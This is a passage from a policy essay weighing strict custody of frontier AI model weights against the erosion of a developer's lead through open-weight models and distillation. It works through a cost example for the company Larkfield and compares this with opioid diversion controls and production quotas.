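The stronger objection is that even perfect custody gains only time. In early 2025, Brundage himself judged that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He thought the American leaders were somewhat further ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek than some commentators believed. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, still trail the best closed ones by months.

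Distillation can shorten the lead, and no control on the weights prevents it. Brundage argues that people overstate the effect. He points out that DeepSeek's R1 fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it was partly distilled from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen proved. That was an early case, and the American agencies' accusations of September 2026 suggest that distillation has since become an industry. But it still requires collecting enough answers and paying for training, which stealing the whole model avoids.

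Even when a developer's lead is short, strict custody can be worthwhile at first, but the case for it weakens as the lead shrinks. Larkfield values exclusive possession of its weights at $500 million. Suppose it expects an open-weight model to catch up in six months, and that the value falls evenly to zero over that time. At launch, a third outside site adds about $18 million a year in expected losses, three times what the refused contract would have paid. With two months left, the weights are worth about $167 million and the extra risk costs about $6 million a year, equal to what the contract would have paid. Larkfield was right to refuse at launch, but four months later it would have no strong reason to. The EU's Code of Practice uses similar reasoning to exempt models that a downloadable one has overtaken.

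This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than $500 million. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a six-month delay gives companies time to repair those flaws before criminals have the same tool. The delay is worth a lot if companies use it that way, but if they don't, custody mostly postpones the damage, and the case for slowing research or shutting out testers is much weaker.

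### Whether the drug system deserves copying

Pharmaceutical diversion control let nearly 11 billion opioid pills a year through on correct paperwork, which makes it an odd model for security. Defenders can say that theft was a tiny share of that total, and there is some evidence from veterans' hospitals that counting and comparing records limits theft. The size of that effect is unknown because there is no country that dropped the counts to compare against.

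Of these controls, production quotas have the weakest case. Wosińska and Graham credit the later progress on prescription opioids to prescription databases, a 2016 prescribing guideline, insurers' limits and the prosecution of pill mills. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026), a shorter version of their paper, places most diversion in prescribing, dispensing and use, after the stage that quotas control. Wosińska and Graham are campaigning for reform, but the timing supports their account. Florida's oxycodone deaths halved between 2010 and 2012, while the national quota was still rising. Canada and Britain leave these medicines mainly to health authorities and rely on oversight of prescribing instead of tight national limits on production.

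The distributors' most important failure was their choice of customers, and Larkfield could repeat it. Even in a month when every count balanced, a customer could buy enough of the model's responses to train an imitation. Larkfield's records would show only sales, as the distributors' records did in Kermit, West Virginia.
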